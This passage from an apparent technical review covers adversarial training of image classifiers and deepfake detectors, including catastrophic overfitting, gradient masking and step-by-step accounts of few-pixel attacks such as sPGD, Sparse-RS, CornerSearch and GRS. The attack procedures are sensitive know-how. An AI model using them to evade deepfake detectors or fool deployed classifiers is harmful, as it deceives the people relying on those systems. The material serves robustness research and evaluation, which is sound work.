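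| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), ImageNet | Ten stored patterns | Training attack rerun | Share of pictures fooled fell from 93.7% to 76.2% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | One-step attack, new at every step | Training attack rerun | Error fell from 70.5% to 26.1% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | One-step attack, new at every step | Different attack, same budget | Error fell from 99.3% to 98.5% |
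| Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan | LocSearchAdv, method not stated | Training attack rerun | Improvement of 1 to 2% |

Among the tests that reran the attack used in training, the local search test is a clear outlier because it showed such a small gain. The two experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that training on stored images does not necessarily lead to so small a gain. However, their attacks follow gradients, while LocSearchAdv starts from randomly chosen pixels and may vary more from run to run.

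Training against strong attacks was also hard in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues trained on images from many-step attacks but gained no robustness, and they suspected that much larger networks might be needed. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 a year later. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) then extended PGD training to ImageNet, using 53 copies of the network in parallel. A failed attempt from 2016 may therefore be due more to network size or the training procedure than to any special property of the attack.

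### Could the networks have improved without a lower error?

Successful LocSearchAdv runs on CIFAR-10 altered about 38 pixels on average, but the search could alter up to 750 of the 1,024. If adversarial training raised the number of pixels needed from 38 to 200, the search could continue for more rounds and the error would hardly change. An attacker limited to 50 pixels, however, would fail on most pictures.

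In the *DeepFool* experiment, the attack's success rate would have been close to 100% both before and after fine-tuning, because DeepFool keeps changing a picture until the network's answer changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues detected the improvement in robustness by measuring the size of the change. When they fine-tuned a network on FGSM images and measured its robustness with FGSM instead of DeepFool, the gain looked larger and an initial loss of robustness did not show up.

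However, LocSearchAdv can fail even when it is allowed to change many pixels. When it had to push the true label out of the top four predictions on CIFAR-10, it failed on about 40% of the pictures, even with the same 150 rounds. If adversarial training had made the networks much harder to fool, some searches would probably have failed too. The large budget could therefore hide a moderate improvement, but it is less likely to hide a very large one.

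### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A rerun of the 2016 test could train two copies of a network for the same number of steps, one on stored LocSearchAdv images and the other on new images generated at each step. If a new search failed much more often against the second copy, the use of stored images would explain much of the 2016 result. That would also count against the explanation given in 2016, because newly generated images are just as unlike natural data as stored ones.

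It would help to test the retrained network on its own training images and on images that LocSearchAdv made from test pictures to fool the original network. If the retrained network misclassified even its training images, the training would have failed, perhaps because the network was too small. If it classified both sets well but a new search still fooled it, the training would have taught it to handle the old attack images without making it resistant to the search.

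A third copy, trained on pictures with randomly chosen pixels altered by CYCLIC, would serve the same purpose as the noise experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues. If it resisted the search as well as the other copies did, choosing the training pixels by search would not have helped. Training each copy several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

The effect of the large budget is easier to check, by reporting the error before and after training for limits of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The average number of altered pixels in successful attacks would not be a reliable substitute. If training protected the pictures that had needed the most pixels, they would drop out of the average, which could then fall even though the network had improved. The median over all pictures avoids this problem if every failed search counts as needing more than 750 pixels.

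## Why can a network resist its training attack and still fail?

If the training attack is too weak to find the most damaging changes, the loss on attacked pictures can fall either because the network becomes more robust or because its weights shift so that the attack produces harmless changes. Rerunning the training attack on the finished network gives a good result in both cases, so telling them apart requires a different attack within the same budget. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, which resisted attacks that took one large step but not attacks that took many small ones, was an early example.

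### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks during training but still resists the training attack. According to *SORA* (2026), this happens mostly in training with one-step attacks, which remain popular because running a many-step attack on every batch is slow. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

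Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with the usual limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the changes FGSM and PGD made to the images, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

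The training loss barely reflected the collapse. Pan blended the collapsed weights, in varying proportions, with a running average of earlier weights that was still robust. As the blend moved from the robust weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Gradient descent on this loss therefore did almost nothing to reverse the shift.

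Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, observed a complete collapse when they trained with FGSM from random starting points and a larger limit of 16/255. The final network classified 80.8% of unaltered pictures and 76.6% of FGSM pictures correctly, but 0.0% of PGD pictures. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. After the collapse, the FGSM changes contain a pattern typical of the picture's class, which the network can use to identify the class, much as in the label leaking Kurakin and colleagues described. When Zhao and colleagues added a loss term that penalised changes close to the average for their class, training no longer collapsed. This supports their explanation, but the resulting network still had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under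 AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks.

If the attack reveals the label, an attacked picture can have a lower loss than the original. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few such pictures appear before the collapse, and that discouraging them during training prevents it.

To remedy this, Pan tests the network with ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robust accuracy has dropped by more than eight points. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, almost the same as the 50.49% that many-step training achieved with weight averaging. The reset works only if the averaged weights stay robust. In plain FGSM training they eventually lose robustness too, so Pan had to combine the reset with a modified loss.

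### Gradient masking

In Pan's experiment, catastrophic overfitting ended in gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but gradients do not lead to them. Accuracy under a three-step version of PGD rose to 86%, but ten steps broke the network. The network would therefore have appeared more robust if tested only with a short gradient attack.

Under a few-pixel budget, gradients can mislead an attacker even without a collapse. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but repainting a pixel can move each of its colour values across the full range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the resulting error:

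| Δm − ⟨g, v⟩ | ≤ λC / 2

Here Δm is the true change in the margin when the attacker repaints one pixel, and ⟨g, v⟩ is the change that the gradient g predicts for the colour change v. C is the number of colour channels, normally three, and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes with the pixel's colour. If the predicted change in the margin is smaller than λC/2, the gradient does not guarantee that repainting the pixel will help the attacker. Gradient masking is the extreme case, where the predicted changes are close to zero.

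The same work compared the effects predicted from the gradient with the true effects for pixels that a search might add to its set. The correlation was weak, between 0.10 and 0.28, on nine networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. It was negative, at −0.29 and −0.13, on two networks trained against few-pixel attacks, so following the gradient on those two was worse than ignoring it. A search that checks the actual loss can still make progress on such networks.

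### How sPGD chooses pixels and colours

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapted PGD to few-pixel budgets. Their attack, sPGD, separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours:

altered picture = x + p ⊙ m

The mask m is 1 at the selected pixels and 0 everywhere else. The array p holds a colour change for every pixel, and the symbol ⊙ means that the two are multiplied pixel by pixel. Since a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, sPGD also keeps an adjustable score for each pixel. With a budget of 20 pixels, the attack works as follows:

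1. Start with random colour changes and random scores. Put the 20 pixels with the highest scores in the mask.
2. Apply the colour changes at these pixels and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values.
3. Move the colour changes a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and keep all colours valid.
4. Raise the score of each pixel whose colour change should increase the loss according to the gradient, and lower the score if it should reduce the loss.
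5. Select the 20 pixels with the highest scores again and return to step 2, unless the network's answer is already wrong.
6. If the mask stays the same for three rounds in a row, draw new random scores.

Step 3 has two versions. The projected version updates the colours only at the selected pixels. The unprojected version also moves the colour changes at all other pixels by the same fixed step, so that these pixels have better colours if they enter the mask later. Zhong and Liu found that neither version was always stronger. Their test suite, sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), therefore runs both and adds Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the network's output scores. Each attack gets up to 10,000 iterations, and sAA counts a picture as broken if any of the three succeeds.

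Zhong and Liu also use sPGD as a training attack, with 20 steps per picture. They call the basic form of this training sAT. Another form, sTRADES, adds the loss on the original picture to a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on the original and attacked versions. Both forms let the attack change more pixels in training than in testing, typically 120 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10.

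PGD₀, an earlier gradient attack, can leave a network vulnerable because it searches poorly. It takes a gradient step and then projects the result back into the few-pixel budget. A network trained on images from PGD₀ had a robust accuracy of 56.0% when Zhong and Liu reran that attack, but only 2.4% under sAA, with a budget of 20 pixels in both tests. The projected version of sPGD alone reduced robust accuracy to 9.9%. The network's gradients could therefore still lead to adversarial examples for most images, but PGD₀ used them poorly.

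### Training with a single step of sPGD

Twenty steps per picture make training slow, so Zhong and colleagues tried a single step. They used a PreActResNet-18, a common mid-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Under sAA with 20 pixels, robust accuracy was as follows:

| Training method | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

The one-step sAT networks looked robust under their own training attack. Zhong and colleagues trained three of them with different pixel budgets, then attacked each with one-step sPGD at 20 pixels. They also tested weaker versions of the attacked pictures, made by multiplying every colour change by the same factor. The table gives the share of pictures each network classified correctly.

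| Pixels allowed in training | Unaltered | 20% of the change | 60% of the change | Full change | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 64.3% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The network trained with 20 pixels classified 90.4% of the attacked pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of the unaltered ones. The attack must therefore have turned wrong answers into right ones for at least 12.9% of the pictures. Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, could not exceed 77.5%. This resembles label leaking, since one-step sPGD also uses the true label.

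Zhong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, although it develops differently from the ℓ∞ case. In their experiments, accuracy on unaltered images fluctuated strongly throughout training, but the network did not suddenly switch from robust to fragile within a few batches. Random starting points, which often prevent the collapse under other perturbation budgets, did not help.

### Poor pixel locations

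Zhong and colleagues conclude that the attack fails because it selects the wrong pixels. They reached this conclusion by testing whether the attack chooses the right direction but goes too far. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a full step can jump over a region of adversarial examples that a shorter step in the same direction would reach. When they weakened the changes, the lowest accuracy at any strength was 69.1% for the network trained with 20 pixels, far above the 0.0% under sAA. Shortening the step therefore does not reveal most of the adversarial examples.

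A one-step attack could easily miss the pixels that would fool the network, because there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels. One-step sPGD computes the gradient at one random set, updates the scores once, and switches to a new set without checking whether it raises the loss. With 20 steps, the attack still tries only about 20 sets, but it can use each gradient to correct earlier choices.

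Zhong and colleagues also directly compared the pixels chosen by one-step sPGD and sAA and found almost no overlap. This is weaker evidence than the rescaling test because they used networks trained with 20 steps rather than the collapsed ones, and because two successful attacks could choose different pixels if many sets of pixels would fool the network.

A training attack that can change more pixels should be more likely to hit the ones that matter. If sAA must change 20 particular pixels, a random set of 20 contains 0.4 of them on average, while a random set of 120 contains 2.3. Zhong and colleagues found more overlap when the training attack could change more pixels, but the network still failed, and the change lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 32.5%.

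### Why the few-pixel loss is rough

The unstable training led Zhong and colleagues to examine how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Each training step relies on the gradient at the current weights, which is a poor guide if the gradient is very different a short distance away. Under standard smoothness assumptions about the network, they derive this bound for two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

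‖∇L*(θ₁) − ∇L*(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B, where B = K‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4M

L* is the worst-case loss on a picture, ∇L* is its gradient with respect to the weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the most damaging changes to the picture for the two sets of weights. A, K and M are constants that describe the network. For a smooth loss, the difference on the left would shrink to zero as the two sets of weights became closer. Here the bound never falls below B, however close they are, because the most damaging change can shift abruptly. For example, a small weight adjustment might protect a frog picture against changes to 20 pixels near its top edge, making changes to 20 pixels near the bottom the most damaging. The next training step then uses a picture with a completely different set of pixels changed.

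Zhong and colleagues argue that these jumps can be larger under a few-pixel budget. In their example, the training budget is 120 pixels, or 360 colour values. Two perturbations with no pixel in common can differ in 720 values, each by up to the full range of 1, so the absolute differences sum to at most 720. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, all 3,072 values can differ, but each by at most 16/255, so the sum is at most about 193.

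This comparison depends on the budget and the distance measure. With 20 pixels, the maximum sum is 120, less than in the ℓ∞ case. Straight-line distance reverses the order, with a maximum of 11.0 for 20 pixels and 3.5 for the ℓ∞ budget. With a single pixel, the maximum is smaller than in the ℓ∞ case by either measure. The lemma also gives only an upper limit on how much the gradient can change, so it cannot show that one loss is rougher than another.

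Zhong and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the weight gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks on the same network. The average distance between them was 15.8 for a budget of one pixel and 0.00067 for the ℓ∞ budget, a ratio of more than 20,000. The loss also curved more sharply under the one-pixel budget than under the ℓ∞ budget, and more sharply still under larger pixel budgets. The distance bounds suggest a smoother loss for one pixel than for ℓ∞, so something else must contribute to the roughness there. Part of the contrast may come from the choice of networks, because the ℓ∞ network was trained with GradAlign, which is designed to keep gradients on original and attacked pictures aligned.

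A further experiment suggests that training against a stronger attack does not always prevent collapse. Twenty-step sAT normally stops attacking a picture as soon as the network misclassifies it. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule and trained with 40 pixels, the network collapsed despite the 20 steps, and its weight gradients became very large. With 120 pixels, training without the rule failed altogether. The stopping rule makes the training pictures less extreme, which apparently helps keep the loss manageable.

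### Repairing one-step training

Zhong and colleagues' repair makes the loss smoother in two ways. The first is to use soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes instead of giving all of it to the true one. They take these labels from self-adaptive training, which updates each label during training:

new label = 0.9 × old label + 0.1 × current prediction

If a picture has the label "frog" with probability 1 and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.7, the new label gives it 0.97. The updates start halfway through training. The repair also uses a trade-off loss, which combines the losses on the original and attacked pictures:

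loss = (1 − α) × loss on the original + α × loss on the attacked picture

With α = 0.75, as in the experiments, the term in B that depends on the distance between the worst changes falls by a quarter. The loss on the original picture does not jump when the worst change does, so including it makes training more stable. sTRADES already combines both ideas, because it includes the loss on the original picture and uses the network's prediction on that picture as a soft label for the attacked one.

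Before attacking the training pictures, Zhong and colleagues also added random noise to up to twice as many pixels as the training budget allows. The table gives robust accuracy under sAA with 20 pixels after one-step training.

| Additions | sAT | Trade-off loss | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% |
| Random noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% |
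| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% |

Self-adaptive labels made the largest difference, while the trade-off loss had little effect on its own. Changing the training attack's objective also helped. In the sTRADES column, sPGD maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and robust accuracy without any additions is 31.0%. This rose to 55.4% when sPGD instead maximised the difference between the network's predictions on the original and attacked pictures.

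Smoothness alone does not explain these results. Zhong and colleagues prove that any soft label lowers or leaves unchanged their bound on how fast the loss can change. Yet label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability to the other classes, left robust accuracy at 0.0%. The successful labels came from the network's own predictions, so their content seems to matter as well as their softness. Several remedies developed for ℓ∞ training, including GradAlign, also scored 0.0% when used alone.

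Training the one-step network with the full repair took 50 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 22 minutes for twenty-step sTRADES with the same additions. The twenty-step network had a higher robust accuracy, 65.5% against 63.0%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.7 points, so the gap is probably real. Plain twenty-step sTRADES had a slightly lower robust accuracy than the repaired one-step network, at 61.7%, but it classified 89.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 82.5%.

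The gap was larger on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With 12 pixels, the best one-step network reached 67.8% and the best twenty-step network 77.6%. The repair also worked on other network designs. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, from 0.8% with one-step sAT to 78.6%.

### Deepfake detectors trained on one attack

A similar pattern appears in detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos. They used three attacks, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255: FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, which also exploits patterns in an image's frequencies. For adversarial training, they trained each detector from scratch on 80% unattacked and 20% attacked pictures.

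After FGSM training, only 0.05% of FGSM pictures fooled Xception, one of the five detectors, but 53.8% of PGD pictures did. The table gives the average share of attacked pictures that fooled the five detectors.

| Training attack | FGSM pictures | PGD pictures | FPBA pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| FPBA | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |

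Results differed widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. After FGSM training, pictures altered by the PGD attack fooled a detector called SRM in 7.9% of cases and another called RECCE in 72.0%.

Serrano and colleagues built the test pictures against normally trained detectors and then showed them to the retrained ones. The near-zero figures therefore show that a retrained detector can handle pictures made with a familiar method, but a new FGSM or PGD attack on its current weights might succeed much more often. The results also don't establish gradient masking, because the attacks never used the retrained detectors' gradients. Serrano and colleagues report that they saw no catastrophic overfitting, but they base this on performance on unaltered pictures, which can stay high or even improve when such overfitting occurs.

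The strength of the training attack does not fully explain the pattern either. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM, yet FGSM pictures still fooled the PGD-trained detectors 31.1% of the time. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors learn the traces a particular attack leaves in a picture. Training on several attacks helped, but mostly against the attacks included. PGD pictures fooled detectors trained on both FGSM and FPBA 29.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% after FGSM training alone. Training on all three attacks reduced the average rate across them to 1.1%.

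## Do networks trained on few-pixel attacks resist a different few-pixel search?

Networks trained on few-pixel attacks resist a different few-pixel search much better than ordinary networks do, but not as well as they resist the attack they were trained on. The gap between the two attacks can exceed 50 percentage points. A small experiment in 2019 had already shown both this gap and the gain over ordinary networks.

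### An early test with CornerSearch

Croce and Hein trained networks on images from PGD₀, the early gradient attack for few-pixel budgets, and then attacked them with CornerSearch, which uses only the network's output scores. On a CIFAR-10 image, CornerSearch works as follows:

1. Change one pixel to an extreme colour, with red, green and blue each at zero or full strength, and record the scores. Do this for all 1,024 pixels and all eight colours.
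2. For each wrong class, rank these 8,192 changes by how far they shift the scores from the true class towards that class. Make one more ranking for shifts towards any wrong class.
3. Draw two changes from the top 100 of a ranking, apply them together and check the network's answer. Repeat this many times for every ranking.
4. If no pair fools the network, try three changes at once, then four, up to the pixel limit.

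The draws favour changes near the top of each ranking, so the first is 199 times as likely to come up as the hundredth. After the ranking, CornerSearch draws every combination from scratch rather than improving an earlier one, so Croce and Hein use the term loosely when they call it a local search.

PGD₀ could change 20 pixels in training. In the tests, attacks could change 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 15 on MNIST. The tests used 500 images from each dataset, and the table gives the share classified correctly.

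| Dataset and training | Unaltered | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD₀ | 82.3% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, PGD₀ | 96.4% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 48 points against the attack used in training and by 44 points against CornerSearch, so nearly all of the gain carried over. On MNIST, the gains were 71 and 31 points, so less than half of the gain carried over.

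A later test on CIFAR-10 gave a less encouraging result. Zhong and Liu trained a PreActResNet-18 with PGD₀ and tested it against 10-pixel attacks. Robust accuracy was 66.1% under PGD₀, 20.7% under CornerSearch and 16.1% under Sparse-RS. An ordinary network scored only 0.5% under Sparse-RS, so training on a weak attack still gave some protection against a strong one. Their test used a different network from the earlier experiment and let CornerSearch try three times as many combinations, so the two results are not directly comparable.

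### How Sparse-RS searches

With a budget of 20 pixels, Sparse-RS takes these steps:

1. Pick 20 pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour. Query the network and compute the loss.
2. Restore some of the 20 pixels to their original colours, and pick the same number of new pixels elsewhere in the image. Give the new ones random extreme colours and leave the rest alone.
3. Query the network again. Keep the new version if it is better for the attacker, and otherwise return to the previous one.
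4. Go back to step 2 until the network's answer is wrong or the search has used 10,000 queries.

Against adversarially trained networks, the search starts by swapping 80% of its pixels (16 of 20) at each step. This number shrinks in stages to one or two pixels late in the search. Large swaps can lower the margin quickly at first, and small swaps later refine a selection that is already good.

Unlike LocSearchAdv, Sparse-RS keeps the number of changed pixels at 20 throughout the search, can pick a new pixel anywhere in the image, can replace any earlier choice, and keeps a change only if it improves the attack. *Sparse-RS* reports that the attack raised the error of an ordinary VGG network on ImageNet to 98.2% by changing 50 of 50,176 pixels. PGD₀ reached 87.0% with the same pixel limit, even though it could use the gradient.

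### How sAT and sTRADES train a network

Both methods run sPGD for 20 steps on every training picture, with up to 120 changed pixels. Zhong and Liu trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs in batches of 128 pictures. They also made two changes to sPGD for training. For each batch, the attack randomly uses either its projected or unprojected version. It also restarts from random scores only after the selected pixels have stayed the same for ten rounds, instead of three. With only 20 steps, frequent restarts would leave too few steps to improve a selection.

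These settings matter a great deal. Zhong and Liu varied the number of pixels allowed in sTRADES training and tested each network under sAA with 20 pixels:

| Pixels allowed in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% |
| 40 | 39.7% |
| 80 | 54.5% |
| 120 | 61.7% |
| 160 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 55.5% |

Training with the same 20 pixels as in the test therefore gave only about half the robust accuracy of training with 120. Using both versions of sPGD in training also helped. Robust accuracy was 41.5% when training always used the projected version, 39.4% when it always used the unprojected one, and 51.5% when it switched every five epochs. A network trained against only one version may adapt to that version's weaknesses, which would explain the gain from using both.

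Training on Sparse-RS itself is too slow, because the attack's results get much worse with fewer than about 100 queries per picture. Zhong and Liu tried training with 20 queries and obtained almost no robustness.

### The first results, from 2024

Zhong and Liu then attacked the finished networks with 20 pixels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Ordinary training | sAT | sTRADES |
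|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| sPGD, projected | 0.0% | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 0.0% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| CornerSearch | 1.2% | 52.1% | 69.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| sAA | 0.0% | 36.2% | 61.7% |

Both versions of sPGD succeeded on every image against the ordinary network. Against the two adversarially trained networks, they succeeded on few images, and the searches that ignore the gradient did far better. The sAA figures are almost the same as those for Sparse-RS alone, so sPGD succeeded on almost no images that Sparse-RS missed. Testing sAT with only its training attack would have put its robust accuracy at about 75%, more than twice the figure under Sparse-RS.

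The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When attacks could change up to 10 pixels, sAT's robust accuracy was 56.8% under projected sPGD and 41.6% under Sparse-RS. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 78.0% and 61.4% with up to 200 pixels.

On the German traffic signs, sAT scored almost the same under both attacks, with 88.6% under projected sPGD and 88.4% under Sparse-RS with 600 pixels. This may be due to a weakness of Sparse-RS on larger images rather than to better training, because the ordinary traffic-sign network still had a robust accuracy of 18.0% under Sparse-RS, compared with 0.3% under sPGD.

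### More pixels widen the gap

In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reported a new test of the sAT and sTRADES networks. With 20 pixels, sAT's robust accuracy was 75.4% under projected sPGD and 35.2% under Sparse-RS. The figures for sTRADES were 84.0% and 61.4%. All four are within about one percentage point of the 2024 results.

The new test also varied the number of pixels. Each figure below comes from 1,000 or 2,000 test pictures, and a dash marks a combination the test did not cover.

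| Pixels | Ordinary network, Sparse-RS | sAT, projected sPGD | sAT, Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.0% | – | – |
| 5 | 6.8% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 15 | – | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| 20 | – | 75.4% | 35.2% |
| 30 | – | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Raising the budget from 5 to 30 pixels lowers robust accuracy by 54 points under Sparse-RS but by only 8 points under sPGD, and the gap between the two attacks grows from 7 to 52 points. The small drop under sPGD is itself a warning sign, because a budget six times as large should give an attacker many more ways to fool a network.

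The protection is still large. When Sparse-RS could change 10 pixels, the ordinary network classified only 0.1% of pictures correctly, while sAT classified 59.2% correctly. Sparse-RS also needed about ten times as many pixels to do similar damage against sAT, since it reduced the ordinary network to 22.0% with 3 pixels and sAT to 19.5% with 30. Training never used Sparse-RS, so sAT must have learned something more general than how to resist sPGD.

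Other attacks that rely on the gradient failed much as sPGD did, so the problem is not limited to the way sPGD uses gradients. With 20 pixels, sAT's accuracy was 75.7% under PGD₀ and 78.4% under σ-zero, which uses the gradient to minimise a smooth substitute for the number of changed values. It was 73.5% under GreedyPixel in a mode that uses the gradient to order the pixels it visits.

### Why the gradient misleads the attack

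As noted earlier, when one pixel is repainted, the error of the gradient's prediction is at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how quickly the gradient changes. This is Lemma 1 in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

We can derive the limit by changing the colour gradually. At the start, the gradient predicts the rate of change exactly. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient may have changed by up to λt times the length of the full colour change, so the error in the predicted rate is at most λt times that length squared. Adding up these errors from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most λ/2 times the length squared. Each of the C colour values can move by at most 1, so the squared length is at most C.

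For a colour picture, C is 3 and the error can reach 1.5λ. If λ is 0.4 and the gradient predicts that repainting a pixel will lower the margin by 0.5, the true change could be anything from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 0.1. An attacker can be sure which of two such pixels is better to repaint only if their predicted effects differ by more than 1.2.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value moves about 32 times less. The limit on the error for a single pixel depends on the square of the change, so it shrinks about 1,000-fold. The predicted effect shrinks only 32-fold, so the error becomes much smaller relative to the prediction.

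The lemma allows large errors but does not show that they occur, so the same work also tested for them on pictures that a search had not yet broken after nearly 1,000 steps. At each stopping point, it compared the gradient's ranking of unused pixels with the true effect of adding each one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.24 for sAT and −0.17 for sTRADES. For pixels to remove, the correlation was also slightly negative, at −0.15 and −0.14. The gradient picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 13% and 11% of cases, about the same as the 12.5% expected from a random pick.

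On these two networks, the pixels the gradient ranks highest tend to be slightly worse than average for the attacker. Training may have caused this. sPGD chose its pixels by the gradient, so the networks learned to withstand changes at the pixels the gradient ranked high. The pixels that remained vulnerable would then be ones the gradient ranks low. The measurements fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

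Zhong and Liu give another reason, but it cannot by itself explain why sPGD fails on sAT and sTRADES in particular. After each gradient step, an attack must bring the picture back within the pixel limit, which often moves it away from the gradient's direction. This happens on every network, including the ordinary one, where sPGD broke every picture with 20 pixels.

### Why it matters which changes an attack keeps

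Sparse-RS also makes many bad proposals, but it rejects them. sPGD moves to the next candidate even if it makes the loss worse for the attacker, so a misleading gradient can lead it away from a good selection of pixels.

The earlier example of blind proposals, with 50 helpful pixels among 1,024 and at least 10 of them needed among the attacker's 20, shows how much this can matter. For a search that accepts every proposal, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the chance of success at each step by

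C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 of the 20 pixels, and the other factor is an upper limit on the chance that all 10 are helpful. On average, the search succeeds at most once in about 7 × 10⁷ steps.

A search that keeps only improvements can collect the helpful pixels one by one. If it already has j of them and swaps one pixel at a time, the chance of an improvement is

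(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

When j of its 20 selected pixels are helpful, the search can improve only by swapping one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels for one of the 50 − j helpful pixels among the 1,004 it hasn't selected. On average, the first improvement takes 20.1 steps, the tenth takes 44.5, and all ten together take about 300.

*Sparse-RS* contains a similar formula for linear classifiers. If all 20 pixels had to be among the best 50, the formula would give about 2,070 queries, well within the usual limit of 10,000. Real networks are not linear, but in the 2026 measurements the effect of a swap was almost the sum of the effects of its two parts, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00.

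### GRS: gradient proposals with a check on the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to suggest changes but never to decide whether to keep them. It starts with random pixels and colours, as Sparse-RS does, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose some pixels to restore, favouring those that seem to contribute least according to the gradient.
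2. Choose the same number of new pixels, favouring those where the gradient predicts the largest fall in the margin.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours.
4. Query the network, and keep the new version only if the margin has fallen. Otherwise, go back to the previous version and leave the pixels just tried out of the next proposals until a change succeeds.

GRS draws pixels at random with weights e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average. The temperature T controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. For new pixels T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to restore T is 1, which makes such a pixel 7.4 times as likely. GRS uses a lower temperature for pixels to restore because, on many networks, the gradient ranks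 them more reliably than new ones.

A high temperature limits the harm from a bad gradient. If the scores follow a bell curve and the helpful changes have only average scores, choosing new pixels by weight at T = 4 still finds an improvement at least 97% as often as choosing them without using the scores.

With 20 pixels, GRS reduced robust accuracy to 34.8% on sAT and 58.0% on sTRADES, compared with 35.2% and 61.3% for sAA. The difference is clear on sTRADES but not significant on sAT. Out of 2,000 pictures, GRS fooled sTRADES on 100 that all three attacks in sAA missed, while sAA fooled it on 33 that GRS missed.

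Letting GRS accept every proposal raised sTRADES's robust accuracy from 58.0% to 87.2%. sTRADES classifies only about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly, so this version of the attack caused few additional errors. Against an ordinary network, with GRS allowed to change up to 5 pixels, the same change raised robust accuracy only from 6.0% to 17.5%. These results are good evidence that the acceptance rule matters most, because both versions generated proposals in the same way.

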